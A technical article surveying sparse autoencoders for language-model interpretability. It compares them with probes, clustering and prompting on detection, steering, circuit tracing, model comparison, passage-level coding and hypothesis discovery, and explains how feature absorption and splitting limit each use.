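They compared the codes with SAEs on three classification tasks: film review sentiment, comment toxicity and news topic. For each text, they found the word that most influenced the model's prediction and looked up its code. They removed the code's direction from the vector representing the whole text, then measured the accuracy of a classifier trained on the unmodified vectors. For SAEs, they removed the directions of the ten most active latents. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on film reviews.

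| Model | Nothing removed | Random direction removed | Cross-layer SAE | CLVQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.878 | 0.819 | 0.436 | 0.059 |
| BERT | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.466 | 0.531 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.873 | 0.875 | 0.873 | 0.611 |

Garg and colleagues rate a method as better when removing the features it finds leaves accuracy lower. By that standard, CLVQ-VAE beat the cross-layer SAE in ten of 12 combinations of model and task, and came first among all five methods in five. A simpler version that used codes within one layer came first in two, and ordinary clustering in three. SAEs did clearly better on news topics with BERT, where removing single-layer SAE latents reduced accuracy to 0.27, compared with 0.65 for removing the CLVQ-VAE code.

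The most striking result, an accuracy of 0.059, raises a doubt about the measure. Film reviews are either positive or negative, so a classifier with no information about sentiment should be right about half the time. This one was nearly always wrong, so removing the code's direction must have done more than erase the concept.

One possible reason is that each code is an average of whole activations, so different codes may share a large common component. Removing it would shift the text's vector far from anything the classifier saw in training. With RoBERTa on news topics, removing the codes of other words reduced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.29, while removing a random direction reduced it only to 0.69. Removing the text's own code reduced it to 0.10, so the codes contain specific information, but much of the drop occurs even when the code belongs to another word.

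The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because they had between 24,576 and 65,536 latents but were trained on only 9,000 to 16,000 texts per task, far less data than the SAEs in SAEBench. Garg and colleagues tried a second SAE design on LLaMA and Qwen and again found mostly small effects, but they trained it on the same activations.

The gap was smaller when four language models rated how well each method's concepts explained a prediction. On a scale from 1 to 3, CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89 and the cross-layer SAE averaged 1.80. In a human study with 14 people and 19 film reviews, participants who saw only a cloud of words sharing a code guessed the model's prediction correctly 78% of the time, compared with 54% for clustering. The human study did not include SAEs.

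The codes in that study succeed partly because they combine a word with the sentiment around it. The word "entertainment" receives one code in a negative review and another in a positive one, and 91% of the words assigned to the first code come from negative reviews, while 97% of those assigned to the second come from positive ones. Such codes help predict the classification, but they mix word and sentiment because each word gets only one code. Increasing the number of available codes from 400 to 1,200 raised the effective number in use only from 139 to 185.

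## What the features are used for, and how granularity limits the uses

Whether a latent is too narrow or has too many gaps depends on its use. A filter for dangerous requests has to catch nearly all of them, but someone looking for unexpected patterns in a collection of texts can learn something from a latent that catches only half of the relevant cases.

### Detecting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes were k-sparse, with 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were logistic regression on the activations themselves and four other standard classifiers. The score was AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random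 positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. This procedure puts SAE probes at a slight disadvantage, because each added option increases the chance of picking a method that merely fits the validation data. But SAE probes also had a lower average AUC than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

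The researchers had expected SAEs to help most when labels were scarce or unreliable, because a concept that already has its own latent should take less data to learn. They tested training sets with as few as two examples, with as few as 5% positive examples, and with up to half the labels wrong. SAE probes did not improve results on average in any of these conditions, and the findings on Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

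In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this result. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes used the whole text. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines used the whole text too. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more text rather than from the SAE.

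A latent can be narrower than its label. Latent 122774, labelled as firing on mentions of living rooms or parlours, detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Nobody checked whether another latent fires on the French phrase, so the SAE may have split the concept by language or may have no latent for the French phrase. Across the eight datasets with altered test text, SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression. Removing latents that looked irrelevant raised AUC on two of three tasks, but only by 0.024 and 0.052.

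Width made little difference to the SAE probes, while a higher L0 and more latents per probe both helped. A probe on 128 latents can combine the latents that a concept is split across, so the granularity of any one latent matters less. This may also explain why newer SAE designs, including Matryoshka, showed only a slight and statistically insignificant improvement with 16 latents per probe, although Matryoshka SAEs did best in SAEBench when a single latent had to detect the concept.

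Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a task with practical stakes. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Linear probes did better than SAEs and were cheap, and the team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. (Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.)

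Missed cases are a serious problem in such a filter. If 200 requests in a day are harmful, a filter that relies on a latent with a recall of 0.76 lets 48 through. Absorption makes this worse because the misses aren't random. If a latent for one particular weapon has absorbed the direction for "dangerous request", the general latent could miss every request that mentions the weapon. A linear probe avoids this problem because it measures the direction in the activation, whichever latent the autoencoder uses to represent it.

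These results concern the SAEs of 2024. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels leave open the possibility that some future kind of SAE will be useful for monitoring models. They also discuss a contrary result by Gallifant and colleagues, whose SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. Those probes used the whole text, while the baselines used a single token.

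### Steering text

The AxBench benchmark (Wu et al., 2025) tests detection and steering. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes its detection test, which covers 500 concepts and uses artificial texts that do or don't contain each one. Four methods did better than an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, including logistic regression and asking a language model.

To test steering, AxBench finds the latent that best predicts a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and raises its activation while the model answers an unrelated question, such as where to go today. A language model then judges whether the response is fluent, answers the question and includes the concept. Prompting the model to include the concept and finetuning it on responses that contain the concept both worked better than steering with the SAE. Prompting is a demanding baseline because developers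 train language models to follow such instructions.

AxBench's way of choosing latents may also have lowered the SAE's score, since the direction that best predicts a concept may not be the best one for producing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov raised this objection in a 2025 reply, arguing that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. Peng and colleagues count the reply among a growing number of positive results for SAEs on known concepts. AxBench's ranking therefore reflects only one way of using SAEs, and a better selection rule could change it.

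Granularity makes removing a concept harder than adding one. In the proof about absorption, the general latent's decoder direction contains only the general concept, however many cases its encoder misses, so adding that direction still adds the concept. The specific latent adds the general direction along with its own, which does little harm if the specific concept always implies the general one. But when a researcher ablates the general latent, the specific latent still adds the general concept. Splitting causes a similar problem, because the researcher has to find and remove every part.

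Results on removing knowledge or behaviour are mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one experiment in which holding selected latents at fixed values was less effective than simpler methods at making a model forget knowledge about biological weapons. They cite another in which, when labelled data were scarce, ablating latents was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Regular expressions look distinctive, so a few latents may cover nearly all of them.

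*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compared the steering performance of five kinds of SAE, with 1,000 latents from each. It added each latent's decoder direction to the activations at several strengths and had a language model rate how far the text moved towards the concept (C) and how well it stayed coherent (H), both out of 100. The score is

C × (0.7 + 0.3 × H/100).

Unchanged text scores 50. Text that is entirely about the concept but unusable scores 70, so steering that ruins the writing can score higher than no steering. The comparison also keeps only the best steering strength for each latent. An SAE trained on whole passages had the highest average, but the comparison included only SAEs, so it doesn't test AxBench's finding about prompting.

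### Tracing circuits

In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which describe a circuit as a graph of SAE latents. The method starts with a measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. It estimates how much ablating each latent would change this measure, keeps the latents with large enough effects, and estimates how those latents affect one another.

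Absorption adds latents to such a graph. Suppose 1,000 prompts each ask for the first letter of a word that starts with S, and ablating whichever latent supplies the letter lowers the measure by 6. Without absorption, one "starts with S" latent supplies the letter on all 1,000 prompts. With absorption, that latent might supply it on only 850 prompts, and 15 latents for single words might supply it on ten prompts each.

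The general latent then has an average effect of 5.1, and each of the others averages 0.06. A cut-off of 0.1 gives a circuit with one latent, which fails to explain 150 of the prompts. A cut-off of 0.05 gives 16 latents for a single step. Fifteen of them have labels that name a word rather than a letter, so a reader could easily conclude that the model memorized those words separately. Tracing a single prompt that contains "short" would be even more misleading, because the general latent wouldn't appear at all.

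Marks and colleagues used their circuits to find bias in a classifier and remove it by deleting the latents that carry an irrelevant property such as gender. If latents for particular words had absorbed part of the gender direction, that part would remain after the deletion.

Circuit tracing sometimes needs specific latents, however, rather than general ones without gaps. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, a latent for "rabbit" was active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". The second line ended in "rabbit", and interventions supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. A latent for animals in general would not have shown whether the model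 had already chosen a word.

### Finding where two language models differ

In exploratory work, the researcher doesn't know in advance which concept to look for. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses an SAE to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. Perplexity, the usual measure of predictive ability, is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability, but averaging it over a large collection hides the cases where two models differ.

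Their SAE takes 770 numbers for each word instead of either model's activations. A separate model that represents the word in its context supplies 768 of them, and the other two are the probabilities that the two models gave to that word. Since two numbers would have little influence among 770, they scale the probabilities up to make up 70% of the input's magnitude. The SAE has 3,000 latents, with an average of 50 active per word, and is trained on about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and academic papers.

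A latent counts as a difference between the models only if there is a large enough gap in probability for the words that activate it most strongly. A language model then writes a description of the latent, which the researchers correct or discard. The descriptions are often very narrow, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements.

The number of latents that separate two models doesn't follow the gap between their perplexities. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a worse perplexity on these texts than the base model (13.9 against 9.9), but 17 of the 26 latents that separated the two favoured the chat version, many of them for narrative style and common phrases. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size differed on the most latents, though their perplexities were within 0.1 of each other.

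Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether the differences show up when the models write freely. They chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, that one of the two 13-billion-parameter models predicted better than the other, and counted them in 500 texts from each model. Six were significantly more common in the texts from the model that predicted them better. Only three would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests, and the strings were mostly punctuation and formatting, so this is modest support for the method.

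Splitting is useful here because "archaic spelling in historical texts" is more informative about a model than "spelling". The researchers also grouped narrow latents into broader categories afterwards. The exact size of the dictionary seems less important, since using 4,000 or 5,000 latents, or fewer active ones, had no consistent effect on the number or kind of differences they found.

### Passages instead of tokens

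Width and L0 affect how finely an SAE divides concepts. The amount of text each code describes is a second kind of granularity. An SAE trained on single tokens has to reconstruct spelling, punctuation and grammar at every position, which uses up much of its limited number of active latents. *Beyond Token Scale* instead trains SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens.

Its designs start by averaging a chunk's activations over all its tokens, then compute a single sparse code for the average. Averaging favours features that stay active across many tokens. Suppose a feature for one word has strength 10 on a single token in a chunk of 128, and a feature for the topic has strength 1 on every token. The word feature contributes 10/128, or about 0.08, to the average, and the topic feature contributes 1.

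If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of two neighbouring chunks in a document, the three designs differ in what the SAE has to produce:

| Design | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | μ_A | μ_A |
| Cross-Chunk | μ_A | μ_B, and the reverse |
| Joint-Chunk | μ_A | μ_A from all the latents, and μ_B from the first half |

The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the activations for A contain nothing copied from B. Cross-Chunk must use what the passages have in common, such as their subject, to predict B, because the exact wording of A rarely helps much.

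The experiments used a 9-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3.5 family. All the SAEs had 65,536 latents and the same limit on active latents per code, and all were trained on the same billion tokens of text. Differences between them therefore come from the unit of text and the training target, not from width.

In the main retrieval test, each SAE compared the code of one passage with the codes of 749 others, only one of which came from the same document. The two passages from that document shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal, the best token-level SAE, and 0.7% for random guessing. Temporal is trained to keep some of its latents similar from one token to the next. In one successful match, both passages were about volcanic activity but had no content words in common.

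The test suits Cross-Chunk well because Cross-Chunk was trained to predict one part of a document from another. The other candidates matched the right passage in length but not in subject, so recognizing the subject would often be enough to pick the right one. In a test less similar to Cross-Chunk's training, the SAEs were used to assign new scientific papers to one of eight fields by comparing the papers' codes with those of older papers. Cross-Chunk was right 77.4% of the time and the better token-level SAE 74.5%, a much smaller lead than in the first test.

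Chunk-level latents also seem more general. A language model checked 1,000 random latents from each dictionary for a shared meaning that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain. It found one for 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's latents and 17.2% of those from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

The reasoning tests show that token-level latents can miss backtracking when the words that often accompany it, such as "wait", are absent. An example is "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". On passages rewritten to remove such cues, Mean-Chunk's latent detected 66% of backtracking, while the latents of the two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. This test was especially hard for the token-level latents because the rewriting removed the words they had responded to. Temporal did best on the original passages.

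The combined score for detecting cue-free passages and rejecting misleading ones, averaged over five kinds of reasoning, was 46.6% for BatchTopK and 25.9% for Temporal. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59% and 64%, not far above the 50% that a latent would score if it never fired.

The loss of detail rules out other uses. A chunk-level code can show that a passage contains backtracking but not which word begins it. It also cannot help trace how a model names the first letter of "short", because that computation depends on the activation at a single token.

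### Is discovery a better use than detection?

Peng and colleagues argue that the disappointing results and the promising ones come from different kinds of task. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept, and good methods exist that don't need an SAE. In discovery, the researcher is trying to find out which concept matters, and the answer can be a familiar one, such as surprise. Logistic regression and prompting are less suited to discovery because they don't produce a list of candidate concepts.

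Their main evidence is work by Movva and colleagues (2025) on generating hypotheses from text, for example about which headlines attract readers. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the latents that best predict engagement and has a language model describe them. The hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, prompting a language model or the same procedure without an SAE. People also rated them more helpful. A similar method, applied to the human judgements that developers use to train chatbots, showed that raters often preferred toxic responses.

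Missed cases matter less in this kind of work. Suppose 500 of 10,000 headlines mention protests and have an average engagement of 1.2, against 1.0 for the rest. If a latent fires on a random 300 of those 500 and on no other headlines, the measured difference in engagement between headlines where it fires and those where it doesn't would be 0.196 instead of 0.2. Used as a filter for protest headlines, the same latent would miss 40% of them.

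With absorption, the 200 missing headlines could all be of one kind. If they are all about strikes and attract no extra readers, the difference measured with the latent is still 0.2, but the true figure for protests is 0.12. Peng and colleagues answer that once the concept has a name, a researcher can label the headlines directly and measure the effect without the latent. This corrects the estimate, but it can't recover a concept whose latent misses so many examples that the concept never made the list.

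The division between the two kinds of task is not absolute. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may yet prove useful for known concepts, and that some researchers consider problems such as steering more important than discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues object more directly that simple baselines can also make discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, they found that one of the most predictive latents fired mainly on punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about style. When they ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier on other text, it was also most active on punctuation and would have revealed the same flaw in the dataset.

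In another case, a latent for ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to errors in a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. They again found the same problem with logistic regression. But on the sentences whose labels seemed wrong, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the trained classifiers, perhaps because it was not trained on the faulty labels. They also see an advantage for SAEs in principle, because a classifier combines everything that predicts the label into one direction, whereas an SAE can separate it into several latents for a researcher to inspect.

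A more basic problem for discovery is that an SAE can miss many features even when it reconstructs activations fairly well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in artificial data. Checking a hypothesis afterwards protects against false discoveries but does not recover missed features. Training more SAEs with different random seeds would reveal some of them, since each run finds latents that others miss.
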